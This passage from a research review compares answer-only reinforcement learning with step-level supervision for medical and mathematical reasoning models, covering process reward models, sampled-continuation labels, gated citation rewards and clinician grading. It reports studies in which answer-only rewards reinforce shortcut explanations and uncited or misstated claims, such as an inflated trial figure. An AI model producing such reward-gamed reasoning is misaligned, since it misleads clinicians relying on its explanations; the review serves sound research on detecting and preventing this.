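where $\nabla$ marks the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make that text more likely. The same $R$ multiplies both terms, so a right answer makes the explanation before it more likely, sound or not. This is a failure of credit assignment: the reward comes at the end, and nothing in the formula identifies which sentences earned it.

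Zhou and colleagues define a spurious shortcut as an explanation that is not enough to reach the answer, written by a model that still answers correctly using associations it learned in pretraining. According to their theorem, answer-only training makes any shortcut that ends in a right answer more likely. The theorem covers a single response, so it doesn't settle what happens over thousands of them, where the same bad reasoning will often end in a wrong answer and training will then make it less likely. If most responses that misread the ALP go on to wrongly choose the antimitochondrial antibody, training discourages the misreading more often than it reinforces it.

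Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, worked out the average. Suppose a share $p$ of the responses to a question reason soundly. A sound response ends in the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and an unsound one with probability $\beta$. In a large group, the average advantages approach

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\quad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

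where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Sound reasoning therefore gains on average whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, even though no one has looked at it. How much it gains depends on the gap. Here are some invented cases with $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.9$:

| Unsound reasoning ends in the right answer | For example | Average advantage of sound reasoning | Average advantage of unsound reasoning |
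|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of the time | A long calculation | +0.90 | −0.90 |
| 20% | A blind guess among five options | +0.70 | −0.70 |
| 80% | The model remembers most answers | +0.14 | −0.14 |
| 95% | Memory is more reliable than working it out | −0.09 | +0.09 |

In the last row the sign flips, so training favours the unsound explanations. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail in this way when a model's biases happen to produce correct answers, and they suggest human feedback as one remedy.

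### Better reasoning in mathematics

Wen and colleagues tested their prediction on Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained on mathematics with answer-only reinforcement learning, sampling up to 1,024 solutions per problem. When they checked only final answers, the original model caught up with the trained one given enough attempts. When they also required sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, however many attempts both had. AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999, so a guess is rarely right.

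A model judge graded the reasoning in each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its grades on the hardest problems by hand. The advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets, and it disappeared on a third with many physics questions.

They also repeated the training themselves and tracked it step by step. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the start. After 180 steps, nearly every answer to the easier training questions was right, but the judge still found flaws in a substantial fraction of the explanations. Answer-only training can do little about those flaws, because every advantage is zero when every response in a group is right.

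### Large accuracy gains in medicine

The main argument for answer-only rewards in medicine is that they improve accuracy, and the evidence for this is strong. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Wu and Sun, 2025) presents EHRMind, a method for training models to answer questions about electronic health records. In one of the tests, MedCalc, the model reads a patient's notes and works out a result such as a risk score or a converted drug dose. Answer-only reinforcement learning raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 9.7% to 41.3%, above the 37.9% that GPT-4 scored without special training. The small model reached 52.0% when it was trained to imitate about 2,000 worked examples before the reinforcement learning.

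The model improved on the kinds of calculation it could already sometimes do. For each of the seven kinds, Lin and colleagues measured how often the untrained model got at least one of 12 attempts right, and this rate closely predicted the improvement ($R^2 = 0.91$). The rate for dosage conversion was 3.4%, and reinforcement learning alone did not change the test score of 7.5%, because a reward for right answers cannot teach a conversion factor that the model never produces. With the worked examples first, the score rose to 80%.

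No one graded the explanations on MedCalc, but they probably improved anyway, at least for the formula-based questions. A model that copies the wrong laboratory value or gets the formula wrong will seldom reach the exact result, so $\beta$ is low.

Lin and colleagues also trained models to predict from a patient's record whether a disease such as pancreatic cancer would follow. Because the answer is yes or no, a model can often get it right even when its explanation is empty. The model trained by reinforcement learning alone wrote much shorter explanations than the one that had first imitated examples. GPT-4o compared 100 pairs of explanations for each of four diseases and preferred those from the model that had imitated examples every time. For heart attacks, the model with the poorer explanations was slightly more accurate, with a balanced accuracy (the average over patients with and without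 the disease) of 68.2% against 67.4%. Lin and colleagues suspect that a two-way choice lets a model earn rewards using shallow decision rules.

GPT-4o may have preferred the second model partly because its style was familiar, since GPT models had written the examples it imitated. The preference is therefore weaker evidence than the shrinking.

### Right answers with unsupported citations

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) compared explanations under different rewards while keeping the rest of the set-up fixed. Their model searches clinical guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and medical paper abstracts. It then writes an evidence summary, in which every claim should cite a numbered search result, and answers the question. They trained three versions of the model from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

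Chen and colleagues trained the supervised version to imitate 38,000 search-and-answer records from stronger models, selected for correct answers and well-supported claims. The answer-only version started from the supervised one and was then trained with GRPO, receiving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The gated version also started from the supervised one, but it earned credit for a correct answer only if its citations held up.

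| Version | Accuracy | Claims uncited or unsupported by their citation | Overlap with physicians' key claims (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Answer-only reward | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Gated reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

Answer-only training raised accuracy by five points but nearly doubled the share of claims that a reader could not verify from the citation. The gated version's accuracy differed from that by half a point, which is within run-to-run variation. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Its share of failing claims rose from 15.2% to 30.5% with answer-only training and was 4.3% with the gated version.

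One of the paper's cases illustrates failed claims. It asks for the best first drug treatment for a 62-year-old man who has had a heart attack and is newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. Both reinforcement-trained versions correctly answered metformin plus empagliflozin. The answer-only version ran one search, found the guideline, and then added two claims from memory without citations. One was that empagliflozin cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial's figure for those events was 14%; the 38% was for cardiovascular deaths. A doctor who trusted the explanation would overestimate the benefit almost threefold. The other claim, about kidney function, was roughly correct but also counts as a failure because it has no citation, so the 31.8% includes claims that aren't false.

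### The gated reward

The reward for the third version is

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gate $\mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0]$ is 1 when $r_{\text{faith}}$ is positive and 0 otherwise. $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of searches that returned relevant material. $r_{\text{concise}}$ is a penalty that grows with the number of searches, from 0 to −1 at eight searches, which discourages the model from piling up sources until one fits.

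For $r_{\text{faith}}$, a small language model trained to recognise when one text implies another gives each claim a support score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, based only on the sources that the claim cites. An uncited claim gets 0. Then, for a summary with $n$ claims,

$$r_{\text{faith}} = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i & \text{if every } s_i > 0.7 \\ -0.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so one bad claim is enough to close the gate.

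In the diabetes case, the answer-only version's response would have earned about −0.06 under this formula, if its one search counted as relevant. It would have received nothing for the right answer, 0.2 for the search, −0.25 for the failed claims and −0.01 for length. The gated version ran three searches and cited a source for each of its three claims. If the support scores averaged 0.9 and all three searches were relevant, it earned about 1.61. An answer-only reward would have been 1 for both responses.

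The gate prevents failures that a bonus for good citations alone does not. When Chen and colleagues removed the gate but kept the bonus, $0.5\,r_{\text{faith}}$, 12.8% of claims failed, compared with 4.7% with both and 28.5% with neither. Raising the bonus's weight from 0.5 to 1 brought more of the physicians' key claims into the summaries, but the model also began to hedge and lost about a point of accuracy.

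### What physicians judged and what a model judged

A program scored the answers. GPT-5.5 judged whether each cited source supported its claim, so the 16.5%, 31.8% and 4.7% figures are based on a model's judgments. For the overlap scores, three physicians wrote the key claims that a good evidence summary should contain for each of 800 questions, and GPT-5.5 judged which of the model's claims matched them.

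Two physicians also judged 300 cited claims, half from each of the two reinforcement-trained versions. They found 29.9% of the answer-only version's claims unsupported, compared with 5.2% of the gated version's. The sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected, so it is a little odd that these rates are so close to the overall ones. Chen and colleagues rely on the sample only for the direction and rough size of the gap. In a separate blinded comparison on 200 questions, three physicians rated the use of evidence at 4.32 out of 5 for the gated version and 2.87 for the answer-only one.

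Physicians' evaluations thus support the advantage of the gated reward, while the rise from 16.5% to 31.8% during answer-only training is based on evaluations by a model, GPT-5.5. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge gave nearly the same result.

A single overall grade would have hidden the problem. GPT-5.5 also graded responses on five qualities. With answer-only training, the grade for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82 out of 5, but the average across all five qualities rose from 3.42 to 3.65 because the grades for correctness, relevance and consistency improved.

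### Answers that do not need the evidence

A test by Chen and colleagues suggests why citations got worse under the answer-only reward, which doesn't score them. When they replaced the search results with results for unrelated questions, the answer-only version's accuracy fell only from 74.6% to 69.4%, while the gated version's fell from 75.1% to 58.5%. The size of each drop is approximate, because the starting figures exactly match those for the full benchmarks although the swap used only 800 questions. The answer-only version could evidently answer many questions from what it had already learned, without relevant search results.

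In Wen and colleagues' terms, a response that ignores its sources is then right about as often as one that uses them ($\beta$ close to $\alpha$), or perhaps more often ($\beta$ above $\alpha$), since a search can also return something misleading. In the first case, the reward does not preserve the careful citation that the supervised version had learned, and in the second, the reward gradually removes it. This explanation fits the results, though no one has measured $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for this model.

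The same test shows a drawback of the gated reward. A model that depends on its sources is easier to check, but it does worse than the answer-only version when the search goes wrong.

### Requiring the explanation to carry the answer

Chen and colleagues' gate needs a cited source to check each claim against, but CARE, the training method that Zhou and colleagues propose, does not. CARE rewards a response only if it has the right answer and meets two other conditions.

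The first is causal sufficiency. The program hides the question, shows the model only its own explanation and asks for the answer. If the new answer differs from the original, the response receives no reward. The second is proximal learnability, which concerns how surprising the response is to the model, measured by its negative log-probability per token. RPO's added term keeps this same quantity low for winning responses. CARE keeps responses between the 20th and 90th percentiles of recent values. Very predictable responses teach the model little, and very improbable ones are often chaotic text that happened to reach the correct answer and can make training unstable.

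The first condition would reject an explanation such as "these blood tests are typical, so the usual two antibodies apply", because no one could work out "a, d" from it without seeing the question. It would probably accept B, because B names both antibodies and a model that saw only B's text would repeat them. The check tests only whether the explanation leads to the answer, and a false explanation can do that as well as a true one.

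CARE's effect on accuracy was small. Averaged over three medical benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter medical model scored 63.9% before reinforcement learning, 64.3% after answer-only GRPO and 65.4% after CARE. The explanations differed much more. Three human experts read explanations for 500 exam questions that both trained models had answered correctly and classified them by majority vote. They judged 45.0% of the GRPO model's explanations to be spurious shortcuts and 86.2% of the CARE model's to be valid reasoning.

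It is unclear from the 45.0% whether answer-only training created the shortcuts, because the experts did not grade the model before that training. CARE's check rejected 48.5% of correct responses at the start of its training, which suggests that many of the shortcuts were already there and GRPO left them in place. A test that added irrelevant symptoms to the questions gives weak evidence that GRPO also made the problem worse. Performance fell by 13.3% for the original model, 15.3% for the GRPO model and 3.8% for CARE.

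### Where the damage is likely

Chen and colleagues expect the problem to be worst where the model has strong prior knowledge and the reward checks only a closed-form answer, as with exam questions about well-known treatments. They expect less of it for rare diseases and new drug interactions, where the model may have to use the information it finds. They did not test this, but the reasoning is plausible.

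Rewarding only the final answer seems risky for medical exams. The finished Japanese model from Preferred Networks did equally well on the licensing exam with and without explanations, so its right answers seem to have depended little on the written reasoning. Yes-or-no predictions are also risky because a guess is often right. Calculations with an exact numerical result are safer.

A developer can roughly estimate the risk before training by having the model answer without an explanation, or by giving it the wrong documents. If accuracy barely falls, rewarding accuracy will do little to improve the explanation.

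Accuracy after training doesn't show whether answer-only rewards have made a model's explanations worse. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *FaithMed* that answer-only GRPO raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter medical search model from 52.5% to 56.5%, and that adding rewards for individual steps, based on criteria that clinicians helped design, raised it to 61.2%. They scored the reasoning of the untrained model and of the models trained with those criteria, but reported only accuracy for the answer-only model, so its explanations could have improved or worsened.

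## Labelling each reasoning step: people, sampled continuations and model judges

With step labels, C gets credit for reading the liver enzymes correctly, even though it ends with a wrong antibody. B's claim that an ALP of 200 is high is marked wrong, although B ends with the right two antibodies.

Process supervision means training on labels for individual steps, while outcome supervision means training on final answers. Developers usually use step labels to train a process reward model, a network that takes a question and an explanation and estimates the probability that each step is right. They often score the whole explanation by taking the lowest probability or multiplying all of them, so one bad step can give the whole explanation a low score.

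The labels can come from a person who reads the steps, a model that continues from each step many times, or a model judge that reads the steps.

### Labels from sampled continuations

To label step $t$ by sampling, a program gives a model the question and the first $t$ steps and has it finish the explanation $k$ times. The share of correct endings is the Monte Carlo estimate for that step:

$$c_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

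Here $a_j$ is the answer that continuation $j$ reaches, $a^*$ is the answer in the key, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. The soft label is $c_t$ itself, while the hard label marks the step correct if at least one continuation reaches $a^*$.

Suppose a model continues eight times from B's first step, which misreads the ALP. In five continuations, it diagnoses primary biliary cholangitis and chooses the antinuclear and antimitochondrial antibodies. In the other three, it ignores the misreading, diagnoses autoimmune hepatitis and gives the correct answer, a and d. The step's soft label is 3/8, or 0.375, and its hard label is "right", even though the step is false. Now suppose a weaker model, which confuses the two liver diseases' markers as C does, continues eight times from C's first step. That step is correct, but all eight continuations end with a and e, so its soft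 label is 0 and its hard label is "wrong".

How often this happens depends on how easy the answer is to reach. These are the chances that a hard label from eight continuations comes out as "right":

| Step | One continuation succeeds | Hard label is "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step; the answer is a whole number up to 999 | 0.1% of the time | 0.8% |
| Wrong step; the model then guesses on the liver question | 10% | 57% |
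| Wrong step; the model then guesses among five options | 20% | 83% |
| Correct step; the model rarely solves this question | 5% | 34% |

Sampled labels therefore suit problems that the model can usually solve and whose answers are hard to guess. Many medical exam questions have answers that are easy to guess, and the model usually cannot solve the difficult ones.

Sampling from every step also takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces it with a binary search for the first error. For an eight-step solution with a wrong final answer, the program first samples continuations from step 4. If any reaches the correct answer, the program assumes that the first four steps are sound and moves to step 6. If any succeeds from step 6, it moves to step 7. If none succeeds from step 7, the program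 labels that step as the first error. With eight continuations per tested step, this search needs 24 continuations, while testing the first seven steps one by one would need 56. For $M$ steps and $k$ continuations per tested step, the number of continuations grows with $k \log M$ instead of $kM$.

The search relies on each test being right. If the model happens to recover from an error in step 3 when it continues from step 4, the search moves to the second half and never returns to the first.

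Luo and colleagues' full method, OmegaPRM, stores the continuations in a tree and reuses them. It prioritises wrong solutions that branch off from a point where the model usually succeeds, because those contain mistakes the model could have avoided. They collected 1.5 million step labels without human labellers. A process reward model trained on these labels, combined with voting among many solutions, raised Gemini Pro's score on a set of competition problems from 51% to 69.4%. Some of that gain probably comes from the voting.

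### People mark the steps

The first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task used grade-school word problems. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind showed people a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it was incorrect or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right solution. Every step before the mark counted as right, and the marked step and all later ones counted as wrong. The team discarded about a fifth of the data because it came from labellers who often disagreed with others or from ambiguous problems, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

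They started from a 70-billion-parameter model, generated 96 solutions to each test problem and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

| Training of the model | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
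| Imitated human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The kind of supervision had little effect on the answers but a large effect on the reasoning. Most of the effect on reasoning came from imitating human-written solutions. Replacing answer labels with human step labels in the reward model lowered the rate of hidden errors from 4.4% to 3.5%, which is well within the noise. The rate in the last row is 0.5% if both raters had to find a mistake and 6.5% if one was enough.

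Unexpectedly, the reward model trained only on final answers agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the answer labels used to train it. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to their dataset. It would make sense for school arithmetic, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right number, so a model has to learn to detect wrong steps to predict wrong answers.

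In 2023, OpenAI researchers released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels for the steps in model-written solutions to competition problems. The labellers followed detailed instructions, and the researchers tried to show them wrong solutions that looked convincing. PRM800K became the standard comparison for automatic step labels.

### The same test for three kinds of label

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, January 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared all three kinds of label. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set of labels and tested the resulting process reward models in two ways.

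In the best-of-8 test, another model writes eight solutions to a problem, the reward model picks one, and a program checks the chosen solution's answer. In ProcessBench, the reward model must find the first wrong step in a solution or indicate that there is none. People labelled these solutions. The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on sound ones.

| Step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 average | ProcessBench average |
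|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (public Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Sampled continuations (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge (on the same 860,000) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The human labels gave by far the best error detection with the fewest samples, and did so on harder problems than the labellers had seen. But they were slightly worse than the team's sampled labels at picking answers. A simple majority vote among the eight solutions scored 66.2 on that task, better than all four models.

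Only the sampled labels and the judge's labels cover the same solutions, so the 6.4-point gap between them on ProcessBench best isolates the effect of the labelling method. PRM800K has different problems and solutions, which may account for some of its advantage.

The results reverse between the two tests because sampled labels estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point, which is what best-of-8 rewards a model for predicting. A model trained on human labels may give a low score to a solution like B, which has a right answer but a false step. A step checker should do this, but it lowers the model's score when a program checks only the answer.

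ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. On average over its four problem sets, the model trained on human labels found the error in 38.2% of them, while the one trained on Math-Shepherd data found it in 3.8%. Some publicly released process reward models had shifted so far towards judging the final answer that they gave their lowest score to the last step, where that answer usually is, in more than 40% of solutions.

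Sampled labels also made the model reject correct solutions. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets, the model trained on the team's sampled labels accepted only 54.4% of the fully correct solutions. The model trained on human labels accepted 86.3%, and the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 95.4%. This would happen if many correct steps in hard problems were labelled "wrong" because no continuation succeeded. On grade-school problems, which the sampling model could nearly always solve, sampled labels gave the best score.

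### Filtering out bad labels

The Qwen team then kept only the solutions for which the sampled labels and the model judge placed the first error at the same step, about 40% of the 860,000. A model trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

A rough calculation shows that labels are more reliable when two methods agree. Suppose each method independently finds the true first error in a ten-step solution 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine other steps at random. Both are right 36% of the time, and they agree on the same wrong step only $0.4 \times 0.4 / 9$, or about 2%, of the time. So they agree on about 38% of solutions, and about 95% of those labels are correct.

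Real mistakes are less independent than this. The continuations and the judgements both came from Qwen models, which may share misconceptions, and the filter probably removes many of the harder cases. Filtering still worked well on a larger scale. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the half of 3 million samples that passed the filter. It scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 on best-of-8, finally beating the majority vote. The judge used to help filter the data scored 61.2 on ProcessBench, although it was ten times as large.

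*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tried to clean sampled labels without a stronger judge. It compared sampled labels with human ones and found that when a model rarely solves a question, its continuations start failing before the first real error, so correct steps look wrong. A strong model often repairs an error, so its continuations first fail a step or two after it.

Their remedy uses the model's success rate on the whole question, $SC(q)$. They sample steps only for questions that the model usually solves, and near the first apparent error they replace the hard label with

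$$\hat{y}_t = \min\left(\frac{c_t}{SC(q)},\, 1\right)$$

If a model solves a question 80% of the time from the start but only 20% of the time after a certain step, that step's label is 0.25, whereas a hard label would be 1. With 197,000 samples labelled this way, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for PRM800K.

Ding and colleagues' SCAN model had the higher average but was weaker on difficult problems. It scored 45.9 on OlympiadBench, against 50.7 for the model trained on PRM800K, because it accepted fewer than half of the sound solutions. Most of its lead in the average came from the grade-school set.

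Judges that reason at length before deciding did better than all of these methods. In the Qwen team's comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini (2024) scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when prompted to act as a judge, while GPT-4o, which does not reason in this way, scored 61.9. The o1-mini judge was also much better at finding mathematical errors than a small model trained on human step labels, though people still had to supply the test's labels. *StepWiser* (2025) trains judges to write out their assessment of a step before marking it.

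### Steps that rest on medical facts

Many medical steps rest on facts that a judge has to know or look up, such as which antibody marks which liver disease.

In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) retrieve passages from clinical guidelines, textbooks and other medical literature for each exam question. A large language model acting as judge reads the question, the correct answer, the passages and an explanation, and marks each step of the explanation right or wrong. An 8-billion-parameter reward model then learns to predict those marks from the same material, minus the correct answer. Yun and colleagues report that their training data cost under $20.

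One of their examples concerns a patient with Graves' disease, an overactive thyroid condition that can affect the eyes. The first two steps of the explanation correctly connect the symptoms to the thyroid. Step 5 wrongly attributes the double vision to an overactive sympathetic nervous system, when the cause is an immune attack on the tissue around the eyes, and the explanation ends with the wrong answer. Sampled continuations gave the two correct steps low scores. The model judge, which had a passage explaining the cause, marked those two steps right and steps 5 and 6 wrong, as the medical experts did.

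The experts annotated 180 steps from 30 explanations of six questions. On questions that the model answered correctly more than 10% of the time, the correlation with the experts' labels was 0.74 for the judge's labels and 0.70 for hard sampled labels. On harder questions, it was 0.71 for the judge's labels and only 0.31 for hard sampled labels. This drop supports the idea that sampled labels fail where the model seldom succeeds. But with only six questions, the exact correlations could easily change if a different six were used.

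Yun and colleagues used the reward model mainly to choose among 64 explanations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On MedQA, a set of US licensing exam questions, weighting a majority vote by the reward model's scores raised accuracy from 74.9% to 78.2%. They also trained the Llama model to imitate the explanations with the highest step scores, but its average accuracy on a single attempt fell from 68.8% to 67.2%.

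A judge that has been given the correct answer may look for faults in steps that lead away from that answer and overlook faults in steps that lead towards it, as B's do. The retrieved passages can also mislead the judge. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), a large evaluation by experts, found that retrieval sometimes brought in irrelevant material and made models' answers less accurate and less complete. That study looked at models writing answers, but a judge could make the same kind of mistake if it reads a guideline for a different disease.

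### Verifiers that search for evidence

Med-PRM retrieves its passages once, before the judge begins. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Med-TIV, which searches while it reads. Med-TIV writes some analysis of the explanation, looks up a doubtful claim in medical abstracts and textbooks, reads the results and can search again. It finally gives one verdict on whether the explanation contains an error.

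Med-TIV is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct verdict. The labels come from the Med-PRM dataset and apply to whole explanations, so the model writes a step-by-step critique but is trained with outcome supervision. The Med-TIV paper describes these labels as human-annotated, but Yun and colleagues, who made the dataset, describe a largely automatic process.

Using the verifier as a filter before a majority vote raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MedQA score to 75.3%, compared with 66.4% for an ordinary majority vote. Search contributed little of this gain. In a separate ablation, a verifier trained without search raised the same model's score from 61.0% to 69.6%, and search added another 0.9 points. With a different model, search added 1.0 point.

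All of these scores count correct final answers. They show that Med-TIV can identify which explanations are likely to reach a correct answer, but the Qwen comparison is a good reason not to infer that it also identifies the incorrect steps.

### Criteria for each kind of step

A judge can assess whether a step serves its purpose rather than whether it is true. FaithMed (Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) took this approach, drawing on the five stages of evidence-based medicine: ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient and assess the decision. Clinicians helped write 26 yes-or-no criteria for these stages.

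A program then tested the criteria on 300 explanations. It merged criteria that nearly always gave the same result, rewrote those that seldom applied, and removed any that more than 95% or less than 5% of the explanations met. Fifteen criteria remained, and a medical expert made the final edits. Removing criteria that nearly every explanation meets makes sense if the aim is to tell explanations apart, but it could also remove a check for a rare, dangerous omission.

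During training, a model judge applies to each step only the criteria that fit it. A search, for example, counts towards acquiring evidence. The algorithm compares the step's score with the scores of other steps taken in a similar situation, and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the final answer:

$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{O} + \lambda A_{i,k}^{P}$$

Here $A_i^{O}$ is the answer advantage for response $i$, $A_{i,k}^{P}$ is the advantage for its step $k$, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. If B and A began with similar information, B could now lose credit for its misreading but still earn some for its correct final answer.

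Assigning credit step by step improved accuracy more than adding the criteria did. When Zhang and colleagues applied the criteria to each response as a whole, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 56.8%, barely above its answer-only result and well below the 61.2% it reached with step-by-step credit. With one score for the whole response, a good early search loses credit if the model later misreads the results.

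The reasoning scores improved as well:

| Stage (share of criteria met, 4-billion-parameter model) | Before training | Whole-response credit | Step-by-step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 87.0% | 86.7% | 90.4% |
| Acquire | 30.2% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Appraise | 26.1% | 36.4% | 48.5% |
| Apply | 23.3% | 34.0% | 41.4% |
| Assess | 9.0% | 12.5% | 19.1% |

These scores are less independent than the accuracy figures because the model was trained to satisfy the same criteria. Clinicians shaped the criteria and annotated some example responses, but a model judge marked the steps used in training.

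*C-MIG* (2026), another method for medical models that search, uses no criteria. It rewards each retrieval, and each refinement of the retrieved material, by how much it raises the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer. This adds only about 3.4% to the training time per step. Like sampled continuations, the method can reward a false statement that makes the correct answer more likely.

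### What medical step checkers miss

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), first released in April 2026, is a test for models that check each step of medical reasoning. It has 6,500 questions and 113,910 step labels. Each question comes with a sound explanation and a copy in which language models planted errors, drawn from 14 types. One flawed copy includes an invented blood test result for a tumour marker, relies on it in later steps and still reaches the correct diagnosis.

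The team used similar material to train an 8-billion-parameter checker. It found 75.7% of the wrong steps and raised a false alarm in only 2.0% of the sound explanations. How much it found depended heavily on the type of error:

| Planted error | Wrong steps found |
|---|---|
| A changed number | 97.5% |
| Other possibilities dismissed | 96.8% |
| A misleading distraction | 95.5% |
| A missing safety check | 68.8% |
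| A false medical fact | 67.2% |
| A missing prerequisite | 53.4% |

Omissions are hard to catch because the explanation may contain no false sentence. If a model recommends penicillin without asking about allergies, every statement it makes can be true. Catching the omission requires knowing that the model should have asked. Including training cases with missing safety checks raised detection of that error by 20.2 points, but also raised false alarms on sound explanations by 1.6 points.

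Checkers trained for other purposes did much worse. The best mathematical checker found 31.7% of the wrong medical steps. The released Med-PRM model found 83.8% but also flagged many correct steps, and its overall score was 56.1, compared with 75.4 for GPT-5.4 acting as a judge and 86.6 for the team's checker. The team's checker had the advantage of training on the same kinds of planted errors. The benchmark does not test models' natural mistakes, which may look different.

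Again, the checker was good at detecting errors but not at selecting answers. When it alone chose among 64 explanations, it did worse than a majority vote in five of six comparisons. Weighting the votes by its scores improved results in all six, by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

*MedPRMBench* also has the most extensive clinical checking of step labels among these projects. Eighty-six physicians from Chinese hospitals reviewed the candidates, and in nearly every case a different physician checked the result. For 1,000 of the questions, another physician independently labelled the steps of the explanation containing errors. Even though the errors had been planted deliberately, the two physicians agreed on only 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

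However, Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and they excluded 1,600 questions whose corrections failed that vote. This would remove some physicians' mistakes, but also their corrections of errors that physicians can detect but models miss, where clinical review would be most valuable.

Even so, the review improved training. Checkers trained on the unreviewed labels found 70.1% of wrong steps and raised false alarms in 5.6% of sound explanations. With the reviewed labels, the figures were 76.7% and 2.1%, averaged over three training runs. Part of the improvement may come from the checkers learning the reviewers' conventions, because the test labels went through the same review.

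## Clinicians' judgements as training labels

The physicians who worked on *MedPRMBench* reviewed explanations and labels that language models had produced. Clinicians can also judge a model's explanation from scratch by choosing between two responses, scoring one response on several dimensions, correcting its text, or writing criteria that a good response should meet. Response B in the liver question names the right antibodies but the wrong disease. Here is what each format might record about it.

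| Format | What a clinician might record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | A is better than B | Why, and by how much |
| Scores | Answer 5, soundness 1, clarity 4 | Which sentence is wrong |
| Correction | "An ALP of 200 is normal, so the bile ducts are probably healthy" | How serious the mistake was |
| Criteria | "Recognises that the ALP is normal": not met | Faults that no criterion covers |

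### What each format records

Choosing between answers is quick, and most preference training needs only the choice. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians type in their own questions, read answers from two randomly chosen models, and select one answer, "tie" or "neither". The "neither" option matters for pairs like C and D, where C is better but both answers are wrong. An ordinary preference label would not record that both are wrong. The clinicians could also give a reason, but they did so for only 153 of 1,571 choices.

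In *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2024) had four heart specialists judge assessments of 204 real patients in two ways, with different results. General cardiologists wrote some of the assessments and AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google, wrote the others. The specialists did not know which were which. When they compared the assessments directly, they preferred AMIE's on five of ten points and had no clear preference on the rest. When they answered yes-or-no questions about each assessment separately, they found clinically significant errors more often in AMIE's, and the comparisons alone would not have recorded those errors.

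Scoring each dimension separately keeps such differences visible. In *CLExEval* (M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), physicians scored models' explanations of 40 rare cases from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Clinicians had prepared five versions of each case, with progressively fewer clues. On the versions with the fewest clues, GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.453 for diagnostic precision but 0.881 for communication. The physicians scored consistently, with an intraclass correlation of 0.802 (1 would be perfect).

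A developer who wants to train on these scores has to combine them. Suppose a clinician gives B the scores in the table, and gives C a 2 for its answer, a 4 for soundness and a 4 for clarity. Both average 3.3. Any extra weight on soundness puts C ahead, and any extra weight on the answer puts B ahead, so the label depends on the developer's choice of weights.

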